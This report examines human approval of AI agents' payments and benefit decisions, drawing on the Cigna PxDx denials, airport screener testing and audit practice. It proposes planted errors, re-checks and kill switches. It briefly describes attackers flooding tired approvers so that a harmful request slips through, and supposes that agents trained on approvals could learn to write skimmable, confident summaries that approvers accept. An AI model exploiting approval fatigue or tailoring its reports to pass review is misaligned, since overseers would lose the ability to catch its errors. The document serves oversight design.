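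In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would then reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than a proper review would have cost, so the company had no financial reason to deny these claims until a signature could replace the review.

One Cigna document also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found, seven months after the test, that it had been justified.

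Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Doctors who took longer could get into trouble. Debby Day, a doctor who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, checked files that nurses had prepared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she found files with the wrong name, the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed to be assessed for epilepsy. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said that her managers put her on a performance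 plan because of her pace and warned her in 2020 that they might dismiss her if she did not speed up.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director when no medical director was involved (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna replied that its doctors control the software and that this was enough, but Judge Dale Drozd disagreed. He found that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide merely because a medical director "pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025).

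The judge let the case proceed on the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, but removed three plaintiffs from that claim after Cigna produced evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge also dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

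The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left and a similar lawsuit under way in Connecticut. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that question running into March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. The 2025 ruling allowed part of the case to proceed but did not decide whether the denials were unlawful.

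### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents can end up approving proposals too quickly, even if nobody intended it. An agent that asks permission for every step may interrupt its user dozens of times an hour, nearly always to propose something harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result "approval fatigue", meaning that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

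Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness when the US government asked about the security of agents, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. The report also cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to exploit this fatigue. An attacker could flood an approver with harmless requests and then slip in a harmful one.

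Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's agent, whose work a person can usually undo. It is much less suitable for payments, because interrupting the agent after the money has left is too late.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that approvers have stopped checking. In the running example, a perfect approver would accept 99% of payments, while the actual approver accepts 97.3% and the stricter one 93.2%. Someone who approves everything without reading it would accept 100%, which is closer to the perfect approver's rate than either of the other two. The acceptance rate is informative only when the organisation has a good independent estimate of how many proposals are wrong.

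*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported in June 2026 that bank leaders and industry observers feared "automation complacency", in which inattentive workers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. In Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index*, a survey of 230 banking professionals, more than a third named the governance and validation of models as a barrier to expanding AI safely. Both sources report opinions, not how many errors bank staff miss.

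Approvals by tired people can also make the agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may use it in later training. An agent trained this way could learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. In the running example, the approver's log has 30 wrong payments marked as good and 198 correct ones marked as bad, so it would be poor training data. An organisation should not train its agent on such a log until somebody has rechecked a sample of the decisions.

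### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rules. These rules rely on people to notice an algorithm's mistakes, resist its influence and overrule it when it is wrong, which Green says people cannot reliably do. He argues that the rules therefore let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

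An approval step that doesn't work wastes the approvers' wages, but it does more harm when people believe it works, because that belief can change which systems an agency adopts. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 benefit refusals, of which 500 are wrong, and the agency's limit for wrongful refusals is 2%. The agent's 5% error rate is too high for the agency to use it alone. If managers assume that officers will catch 70% of the errors, they expect 150 wrongful refusals, or 1.5%, and adopt the agent. If the officers catch only 20%, the agency wrongly refuses 400 people by using a system it would have rejected without the promise of a human check.

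Cigna's denial letters fit Green's description. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature, which suggested that a doctor had considered the case. A patient who believed that would have less reason to appeal. The signature protected Cigna less in court, where the judge asked what the doctor had done.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that current rules for AI systems list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret the system's outputs and intervene, but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. They also think the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer".

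### Whether staffing, training and authority change the result

A natural reply to Green is that most of these failures involved people who lacked time, preparation or power, and that an organisation that provides all three can expect its approvers to catch errors. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this reply than for others.

Approvers need enough time for each case, since no one can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Robodebt is a rough comparison, because errors multiplied after the department raised the volume of cases and dropped most of its officers' enquiries. But the department also changed how it calculated debts and moved on to less suspicious files, so staffing can explain only part of the increase in errors.

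General training looks less effective. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience in the mammogram study described earlier, and telling people they were responsible made no difference in the hiring experiment. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes an interviewee, Chabria, saying of automation bias, "You can't train that away." That is probably too pessimistic about training in specific errors. An officer who has seen ten cases in which the agent counted back pay as monthly income knows to check for that mistake in the next case, but a warning to "beware of automation bias" doesn't tell the officer what to check.

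Approvers need the authority to reject proposals, but having it does not ensure that they use it well. Some of the Polish employment advisers had this authority only on paper, and Day was under pressure to stop taking the time needed to find errors. The professionals in the European Commission's experiments did have the authority, but were no more likely to reject unfair recommendations than fair ones.

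Some arrangements work. In the review of default judgments, for example, people generally improved on the AI assistant's results. The outside doctor who read van Terheyden's record also disagreed with two Cigna doctors, though one case is weak evidence.

Green's argument therefore seems right about rules that only require a person to be present, but too strong if it means that no approval step can work. It does mean that an agency relying on approvers to make a faulty system acceptable should first show that they catch the system's errors at their normal workload, for instance by planting test errors.

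### Sending approvers fewer cases

The most promising remedy is to give approvers fewer, better-chosen cases. Approvers then have more time for each case, and a larger share of the cases they see contain errors.

Suppose the organisation in the running example can afford only one approver, who has 100 hours a month for reviews. Reviewing all 10,000 payments would leave 36 seconds for each. At three minutes each, the approver can review 2,000. These could be the 500 payments to new or changed accounts, of which 40 are wrong, plus 1,500 others that stand out because of their size or some mismatch. Suppose 30 of these 1,500 are wrong. The 2,000 reviewed payments then include 70 of the month's 100 errors, and one in 29 is wrong instead of one in 100.

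An approver who catches 70% of the errors they see stops 49 errors. Reviewing every proposal would stop more only if the approver could catch over 49% of all errors at 36 seconds per proposal, which seems unlikely when the check requires opening an invoice.

With this choice, 51 wrong payments still go out, including 21 that the approver misses and 30 that nobody reviews. Four more approvers could review the other 8,000 payments, at a cost of $19,200 in wages and about $7,970 for correct payments they wrongly stopped. They would catch 21 of the 30 unreviewed errors, at roughly $1,290 each. If the organisation loses less than that per error, it is better off leaving those payments to automated checks and a random sample.

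Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping an agent's related actions so that a person can judge them together. Twelve payments under one building contract are easier to understand side by side than spread over a week. This differs from Cigna's batches, which let a doctor sign fifty denials without looking at any of them. A grouped review should still give the approver time to review each item and a way to reject one without rejecting the rest.

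### Capping the number of reviews

A daily cap on cases per approver stops the time per case from shrinking as volume grows. At three minutes a payment and five hours of reviewing a day, each approver can handle 100 payments. The software would stop assigning cases after the hundredth, and the rest would wait or go to a colleague. The software must not release the rest automatically, because those payments would then go out without human approval on the busiest days.

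A cap on reviews exposes a staff shortage but doesn't fix it. If 20,000 payments arrive in the first month and the approvers can review only 10,000, the other 10,000 are still waiting at the end of it. The organisation then has to hire people, slow the agent down or decide openly that some payments no longer need approval. Each of these is better than letting reviews get shorter unnoticed. Benefit claims also need a rule that puts urgent cases first, because a family without food can't wait until next month.

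Managers should treat 100 as a maximum, never as a target. Cigna did the opposite by giving its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Approvers can get around a minimum time per case by leaving a file open for three minutes while reading something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking approvers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people learn to satisfy whatever measure their managers watch.

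### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between different kinds of work. Their paper gathers these ideas from earlier research and does not test them, so an organisation should try them before relying on them.

Rotating approvers to other tasks seems most useful when those tasks differ from approving. An approver could review payments in the morning and call suppliers or investigate returned payments in the afternoon. Moving from one queue of invoices to another gives little relief. Investigating errors may also remind approvers that errors happen, because someone who spent yesterday recovering a misdirected payment will probably check account numbers more carefully today.

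A drawback of rotating approvers is that they know less about each case. Someone who has handled the same forty suppliers for a year may notice that one of them never invoices in August. Rotating people within a day keeps most of that knowledge, while moving them to another department every few months loses it.

### Protecting people who refuse

Approvers need to be able to stop a payment without being penalized. A speed target penalizes them for refusing, even if nobody intends it to, because a good refusal takes time. A 20-minute call to a supplier takes as long as nearly seven ordinary reviews, so an approver with a daily target has to rush those reviews or skip the call.

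The simplest protection is to exclude time spent on queries and refusals from any measure of speed. Managers should also accept that many refusals will turn out to be mistaken. Nearly three in four are mistaken in the running example, and an approver who is reprimanded for each one will soon stop refusing. Managers can fairly ask whether the approver had a reason at the time, such as an account number that didn't match the file.

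Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should approve work if they benefit from its approval. A sales manager whose bonus depends on signing up new clients should not approve the agent's checks on those clients. In a benefits office, a team with a target for cutting spending has a similar interest in refusing claims. If the agency cannot separate the roles, it can at least send disputed refusals to someone outside the team. A manager who overrules an approver's refusal should have to record the decision under their own name, which also keeps the approver from being blamed for it later.

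### Practising without the agent

Approvers need to know how to do the work they are checking, and they may forget if an agent always does it for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in. A benefits officer who has not calculated a claimant's income for two years may no longer notice right away that $700 of back pay should not be counted.

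This problem is worse for new staff, who may never learn the skill. An office can rely for some years on officers who learned the rules before the agent was introduced. When those officers retire, their successors may know only how to read the agent's summaries.

It is uncertain how quickly people lose skills in this kind of work. Some people expect the effects to be modest and temporary, since users learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence on whether benefits officers would forget how to read a payslip.

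Officers can safely get worse at arithmetic, because software with fixed rules adds columns of figures reliably. But they need to keep the skills they use to overrule the agent, such as interpreting a contract or deciding what counts as income.

Approvers can stay in practice by preparing some real cases, chosen at random, from the original documents, with the agent's answer hidden until they finish. A colleague then settles any difference between the two answers before the decision takes effect. If each approver prepares 20 cases a month at 15 minutes each, the work takes five hours, or 5% of the 100 hours available for reviews. At $48 an hour, that is a fairly cheap $240 a month per approver. With five approvers, the office gets 100 independently worked cases a month, and some of the differences will show that the agent was right and the approver has been misreading a rule.

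## Measuring whether approvers catch errors

Shorter queues, breaks and practice cases should help approvers, but an office can't tell from its approval log whether they do. Managers usually look at the share of proposals that approvers accept. In each of these three offices it is 99%:

| Office, with 10,000 payments a month | Wrong payments proposed | Wrong payments stopped | Correct payments stopped | Wrong payments sent |
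|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Excellent agent, careful approver** | 20 | 18 | 82 | 2 |
| **Ordinary agent, perfect approver** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Poor agent, approver who rejects every hundredth payment unread** | 600 | 6 | 94 | 594 |

Each log shows 9,900 approvals and 100 rejections. No approval log shows how many of the proposed payments were wrong, so an office has to plant errors or re-check a sample of cases to measure how well its approvers catch them.

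### What to measure

The two main measures are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops, and the wrong-rejection rate, which is the share of correct proposals that the approver stops. In the running example these are 70% and 2%. An office needs both, because an approver could get a perfect score on the first by rejecting everything or on the second by approving everything.

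Wrong rejections are easier to count because they are all in the log. A reviewer can recheck the month's 268 rejections and find that 198 of those payments were correct.

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the test includes. Suppose, as before, that an approver stops 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. The approver would catch about 70% of the errors in a test with 36 easy and 24 hard ones, but 85% in a test with 54 easy and 6 hard ones. A manager could therefore get a good result just by choosing easy errors. To prevent this, someone outside the team should choose the test errors, and the office should report the catch rates for easy and hard errors separately.

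A very short decision time can prove that nobody reviewed a case, as with the 1.2 seconds at Cigna. A long time is much weaker evidence that someone did, since an approver can leave a file open unread. Faster decisions also aren't necessarily more or less accurate. With the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people found errors sooner but judged about as accurately as before.

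Edits and refusals suggest that an approver is reading. *Human review*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log every override and the reason for it. But edit and refusal rates also fall when the agent improves, and an approver who knows that managers count edits can reword a few payment references every day to appear attentive.

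Approvers can put in real effort and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI coding agent whose program had a planted defect that made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Of the extra checks participants made, 35 produced evidence that could have revealed the defect and five concerned unrelated risks. Some participants had the evidence and still missed the defect, yet a log that counted checks would have made them look diligent.

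An office should also calculate each measure separately for each outcome. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's full application but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. A benefits agency that averaged awards and refusals together could miss the same pattern.

### Running a test with planted errors

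A planted test error is a proposal that the office knows is wrong and puts in the approver's queue, with execution disabled, to see whether the approver stops it.

The best test cases are based on the office's own past errors, found through audits, complaints and appeals. Somebody who doesn't work with the approvers copies an old case, changes the identifying details and builds in the error. Some errors should be subtle, such as two swapped digits in an account number or a back payment counted as monthly income. Others should be costly, even if they are rare.

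The set should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Human approvers may do better, but a missing delivery note for an invoice seems as easy to overlook as a missing paragraph.

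Each planted case needs a hidden marker that makes the payment software refuse to execute it, even after approval. Whoever runs the test should first approve a harmless planted case and confirm that no payment goes out. A planted benefit refusal must use a fictitious claimant, because a test on a real file could leave someone without a month's food. Planted cases must also stay out of the accounts and any data that developers use to train the agent.

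If software filters proposals before a person sees them, testers should add the planted errors before the filtering. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Testing only the people would not show which problems the monitors had failed to flag.

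Planted errors need to be spaced out, because approvers who see three strange invoices in one morning will guess that they are being tested. If the office planted twenty errors a month, at random times and spread across all the approvers, the share of wrong payments in the running example would rise from 1% to 1.2%. The office would have 60 results after three months.

When an approver stops a planted error, the system should tell them immediately so that they don't waste time contacting a supplier about it. Missed errors can be discussed in a meeting at the end of the test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, follows a similar order. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes unannounced tests, after which agents discuss the results with officers and local managers to improve training. Approvers should see each case they missed and the document that would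 have revealed the error. They should also be able to argue that the proposal was correct, because sometimes it will be.

### The record in airport screening

Airports have tested their security screeners this way for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted images in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The images were shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, and the system planted one in 2.9% of bags.

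The same airport sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of the items in 1,184 of these covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 46% higher odds of finding the real item.

But the planted images made screeners look better than they were, because screeners detected a larger share of them than of the real items. By the later years, screeners were detecting about 90% of the planted images. Some of these may have been too easy, since screeners in earlier research thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also have come to recognise images they had seen before, which Buser and colleagues could not separate from a real improvement in skill. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%. An office could likewise retire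 planted invoices that everybody catches.

In the covert tests, screeners' odds of finding an item were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest. If they found 90% of items in the simplest tests, they would find about 52% in the most complex.

The study has no wrong-rejection rate because screeners reject many ordinary bags for liquids or laptops, and the system didn't separate these rejections from false alarms. Even less is public about US checkpoints, because the DHS Office of Inspector General, which tests them, treats the number of tests and their results as classified or sensitive. No comparable record seems to exist for people who approve payments or benefits.

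### Distrust and artificial attention

Planting errors is a kind of deception, and approvers may start to suspect that every odd invoice is a test. An office can reduce this distrust by telling approvers that it runs tests, but not when. The airport's screeners knew about the planted images. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a hospital experiment in which the radiologists also knew that cases would be planted. All 14 had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case in their normal work.

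Staff will reasonably worry more about what managers do with the scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for theirs. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, and the statistics support them. Buser and colleagues found that it took 125 planted images per screener, on average, to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores came from real differences between them. For other test lengths they confirmed a standard formula:

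**new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here r is the known reliability and k is the new number of test items divided by the old one. Sixty planted errors split among five approvers gives each approver 12, so k = 12 ÷ 125 = 0.096, and the reliability is 0.067 ÷ 0.367, or about 0.18. If approvers differ about as much as screeners do, more than four fifths of the variation between their scores would be due to chance. An office can use such a test to judge its approval process as a whole, but it would be unfair to discipline anyone over the result.

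Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make approvers more alert and inflate the catch rate. To measure how large this effect can be, Evans and colleagues added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's screening work over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single sitting, where half the cases were cancers, they missed only 12%. The sitting differed from ordinary work in other ways too, but a test with that many cancers would have been a poor guide to how many the radiologists missed in normal screening.

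The remedy is to plant errors slowly, as the hospital did. An office can also plant them permanently, so that any extra attention becomes part of normal work. Airports use planted images partly for this reason, but screeners may then assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no planted image.

### How much 60 planted errors can prove

Suppose approvers catch 42 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%, but with a different 60 errors they might have caught 38 or 46. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a share, is

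**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

where p is the observed share, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 60, this gives 0.688 ± 0.113, or about 58% to 80%. In the running example, somewhere between 20 and 42 of the 100 wrong payments would be going out each month.

Improvements are hard to prove with so few planted errors. If the office introduces a new screen and approvers catch 48 of the next 60, the rise from 70% to 80% could easily be luck. The office would need about 290 planted errors before the change and another 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

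Even a perfect score doesn't prove that approvers catch every error. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 errors is (1 − m)⁶⁰. Approvers who miss 5% of errors would still get a perfect score 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

Using planted errors to measure approvers' catch rate assumes that those errors resemble real ones. A test with sixty swapped-digit errors would give a precise catch rate for swapped digits, but it wouldn't show how often approvers catch other kinds of errors.

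### Re-checking what approvers let through

A random re-check uses real errors and doesn't affect how closely anyone checks the payments the first time, because it happens after the decision. Suppose someone re-examines 500 of the 9,732 payments that the approver passes each month, and after three months finds 5 wrong payments among 1,500, or 0.33%. At that rate, the approver passes about 32 wrong payments a month, with a 95% interval of 14 to 76.

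The office can combine this estimate of missed errors with the number of correct rejections. If a review of the rejected payments shows that 70 a month really were wrong, the catch rate is 70 ÷ (70 + 32), or about 69%. With 14 missed errors it would be 83%, and with 76 it would be 48%. This range is wider than the one from planted errors, but the two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is reassuring. If the catch rate is 90% with planted errors but 50% with the re-check, the planted errors are probably too easy.

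The estimate is too low if the re-checker also misses errors. A re-checker who finds only 80% of them will report 32 when the true figure is 40. The re-checker should therefore take longer than the approver did and be as independent as a good second approver. At ten minutes each, 500 re-checks cost about $4,000 a month.

Large payments need to be sampled at a higher rate. Suppose 132 of the 9,732 approved payments are above $100,000. A simple random sample of 500 would include about seven of them, and any particular one would have only a 5% chance of being included. The office could instead re-check all 132 and a random 368 of the other 9,600, which is still 500 payments in total.

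| | Approved | Re-checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong | Loss per error | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Above $100,000** | 132 | 132 | 1 | 1 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **All others** | 9,600 | 368 | 1 | 26 | $2,000 | $52,000 |

Each small payment in the sample represents 9,600 ÷ 368, or about 26 payments, while each large one represents only itself. Ignoring this difference would give 2 ÷ 500 × 9,732, or 39 wrong payments instead of 27. The single large error accounts for 88% of the loss in this hypothetical month. A benefits agency should likewise sample by harm, re-checking more of the decisions that leave somebody without an income.

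### What outsiders accept as evidence

In a draft, Hsu and colleagues propose that each financial AI agent should have an Agent Reliability Profile, a signed record of what the agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those bounds. An organisation that claims a person approves every material action would have to prove it. The evidence would cover approval times, edits and rejections, and whether the screen shows what the action will affect and its consequences. It would also include a quality check on a sample of reviews and tests with planted errors, which the system intercepts before they take effect. The approval logs would have to come from the agent's actual use, even when an independent assessor does the testing.

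The draft sets no pass mark. Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds still need field testing, and that whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work is an open question. The airport results suggest the tests do predict this to some extent. In the draft's worked examples, a profile lasts one month or until a material change, such as a new model. Repeating the planted-error test after a model change makes sense, because a new model may make mistakes that approvers haven't learned to look for.

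Auditors of company accounts have dealt with this problem for longer. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US listed companies, warns that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. Its guidance concerns managers who review financial results, but most of it also applies to payment approvals. The auditor examines what the reviewer compares, how big a difference must be before the reviewer investigates it, whether the reviewer has the competence and authority to investigate, and whether the reports the reviewer relies on are complete and accurate.

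The auditor then redoes part of the review to test whether it worked in practice. If approvers are supposed to query any invoice more than 5% above the order, the auditor can take a sample of invoices and orders, list the invoices that needed a query, and compare that list with the queries the approvers made. The auditor also follows up some of those queries to see whether anyone corrected the payment.

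PCAOB adds that auditors cannot infer that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts. A payments office that found no errors in a year may have had good approvers, an accurate AI agent, or errors that nobody noticed. Even professional auditors sometimes judge controls on too little evidence. In 46 of 309 audits that PCAOB inspected in 2010, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls.

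### When to tighten, redesign or remove a gate

Before testing its approvers, an office should decide which results would lead it to change the approval step. If it waits until it has the results, people are likely to dismiss the errors that approvers missed as unfair tests.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| **Approvers catch most errors but miss some very costly ones** | Tighten the gate for large payments, with more time per case or a second approver who works separately |
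| **Re-checks find many errors in cases that skip approval** | Tighten the gate by sending more of those cases to a person |
| **Most approvers miss the same planted error** | Redesign the screen or correct the shared misunderstanding |
| **Approvers open the right document and approve anyway** | Redesign the step so that they record their own answer before seeing the agent's |
| **Reviews cost more than they save, even at the top of the catch rate's interval** | Remove the gate for those cases and rely on automated limits and sampling |

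Poor results are often a reason to change the conditions approvers work under before blaming the approvers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in their normal work were found by all six who took part in the later sitting. They had the skill to see those seven, so more training in reading mammograms might not have helped much.

The break-even rule can be used to judge how precise a test has to be. At a catch rate of 70%, reviewing a payment was worthwhile if an error would lose more than about $713. Over the interval from 58% to 80%, that threshold falls only from about $860 to $624, so 60 planted errors are enough to set it. If approvers caught only 6 of the 60, the interval would be about 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, review would be worthwhile only if an error would lose more than roughly $2,500, so the office could stop reviewing payments where an error would lose less.

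The organisation can't remove human approval from decisions that could cause a loss it would not survive, or from those where the law entitles people to a human decision. If approvers miss most of the planted errors in these cases, the organisation should stop using the agent for such decisions until a redesigned approval step catches more.

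## Stopping, reversing and answering for an error that was approved

An approver who catches 80% of errors still approves one in five, so an office has to plan for wrong payments. The harm depends mostly on how soon someone notices the error and whether anyone can reverse the payment.

### How the loss grows until someone stops it

Suppose an approver passes a change to an agent's settings, and the change makes the agent pay some invoices twice. It sends 50 duplicate payments an hour, day and night, each for $500. The amount sent by mistake is

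**50 × (hours until someone notices + hours until someone stops it) × $500**

Bithumb took 20 minutes to respond after an employee found its mistaken payout. The table assumes the same response time and an error that begins just after a reconciliation.

| Time between reconciliations | Duplicate payments | Amount sent |
|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | 21 | $10,400 |
| **1 hour** | 67 | $33,300 |
| **24 hours** | 1,217 | $608,300 |
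| **1 week** | 8,417 | $4.2 million |

These are worst cases. On average, an error that begins at a random time runs for half the interval between reconciliations before it is detected. With daily reconciliation, that means about 617 duplicates and $308,000.

When staff reconcile the records every five minutes, 17 of the 21 duplicate payments go out while they are responding. Reconciling every minute would prevent only about three more payments. Software that stopped the agent as soon as the records disagreed would prevent all 17.

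### Reconciliation and kill switches

South Korea's Financial Services Commission found that the country's five large cryptocurrency exchanges lacked adequate kill switches, which are controls that halt transactions immediately. Three of the five also compared their ledgers with their actual coins only once a day. In April 2026 the commission announced that exchanges must make this comparison every five minutes. A large mismatch must trigger a kill switch automatically, under criteria that the new rules will set. Outside accountants must also verify the holdings every month instead of every quarter.

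Frequent reconciliation helps only if the comparison can reveal the error. If an agent pays credit notes as though they were invoices, the payment orders will still match the bank statement, even if the office checks them every five minutes. The office has to compare its payments with the suppliers' statements to find the error, and those may arrive only once a month.

It is better for an automatic switch to stop the agent only when a mismatch is large, and to alert a person when it is small. Small mismatches are common and mostly harmless, since a bank may record a payment a few minutes after the office does. If every mismatch stopped the agent, work would halt several times a day and staff would probably disable the switch.

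The switch that stops an AI agent should cancel its queued payments as well as block new ones, and it should leave unrelated payments alone. A benefits agency whose only switch stops all payments will hesitate to use it, because a false alarm would leave thousands of families without money. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent without permission, but restarting it should require approval, because whoever restarts it is vouching that someone has fixed the fault.

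### Holding periods

A holding period between approval and execution gives somebody time to cancel a payment before the money leaves, which a kill switch can't bring back afterward. The holding period applies only to payments that a person has already approved, unlike a queue that releases payments after 48 hours even if nobody has approved them.

When a Wells Fargo customer pulls in money from an account at another bank, Wells Fargo generally holds it for three to four business days in case the other bank returns the payment unpaid, according to the August 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement*. Customers can also cancel a future-dated transfer until the bank's cut-off. An office whose bank offers similar terms can create a holding period by dating its payments a day ahead.

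The delay is useful only if somebody looks for errors while it lasts. In the duplicates example, a nightly comparison of held payments with invoices would find the fault before any money went out. The office could also send each supplier the last four digits of the account it is about to pay, using contact details that nobody has changed recently. A supplier with a different account would have a day to object.

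A day's delay matters little to most suppliers, but it can seriously harm a family waiting for its first food benefits. An agency should therefore hold refusals, suspensions and debts before they take effect, keep paying existing benefits in the meantime, and release awards without a hold.

### Releasing a large action in small batches

When one approval covers thousands of cases, the organisation can act on a few first and check the results before continuing. In the earlier hypothetical data match, the software flagged 28,800 families as having emigrated, but 19,800 of them still lived in the country. Suppose the agency had suspended benefits for 200 randomly chosen flagged families and waited three weeks. About 138 of those suspensions would have been wrong. Even if only one in ten of the wrongly suspended families complained, the agency would have received about 14 complaints, a clear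 reason to stop before suspending the other 28,600. Sending the 200 families an enquiry before suspending anyone would have been better still.

The first batch must be a random selection. If staff choose the simplest cases, the batch will go well and show little about the rest. A small batch is also likely to miss rare errors. If 0.1% of cases contain a serious error, a batch of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one.

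The wait between batches has to be long enough for an error to show. Employees notice a missing salary within a day or so, but a person who receives a wrong debt demand may need weeks to find old payslips. An agency that releases the next batch of demands after two days will mistake a lack of complaints for evidence that the first batch was correct.

### Who can undo each kind of action

Some actions stay within one organisation's records, and others need the agreement of somebody who may have no reason to give it.

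| Action | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Ledger entry** | The organisation that made it | Minutes to hours |
| **Consumer credit card payment** | The card issuer, after a dispute | Up to about three months |
| **Wire transfer** | The recipient or the recipient's bank, in most cases | Days if they agree, years if they go to court |
| **Instant bank transfer** | The recipient, in most cases | No guaranteed time |
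| **Cryptocurrency payment** | The recipient | Minutes if willing, otherwise perhaps never |
| **Stopped benefit** | The agency, or an appeal body | Days if the agency agrees, often months on appeal |
| **Debt demand** | The agency, a tribunal or a court | A day to withdraw it, sometimes years to refund it |

Citigroup reversed its $81 trillion ledger entry in several hours because it owned both accounts. Consumers have fairly good protection when they pay by card. US law lets a cardholder dispute a purchase that did not arrive as agreed, and the issuer must resolve a billing dispute within 90 days. The merchant usually bears the loss, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* by the law firm Goodwin.

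Wires are much harder to reverse. Under the Wells Fargo agreement, a wire is generally final once the customer has ordered it. The exceptions are future-dated wires and consumers' international wires, the latter of which can be cancelled within 30 minutes. The bank can try to cancel a wire on request, but it accepts no liability if it fails, and it refunds the customer only after it gets the money back. A customer has 14 days from the bank's notice to report an error. If the name and account number on the order belong to different people, the bank uses the number. An office therefore has to check the payee before it pays, because it can't rely on the bank to notice that the account number given for "Norden Office" belongs to someone else.

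Instant transfers reach the recipient within seconds and are normally final too, so the sender's bank can do little more than ask for the money back. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue*, summarizing a paper on agents' payments, notes that cryptocurrencies often have no established system for refunds or disputes. Bithumb got most of its coins back the same day largely because they were entries in its own ledger. If customers had moved them to outside wallets, the exchange would have had to persuade each customer to return them.

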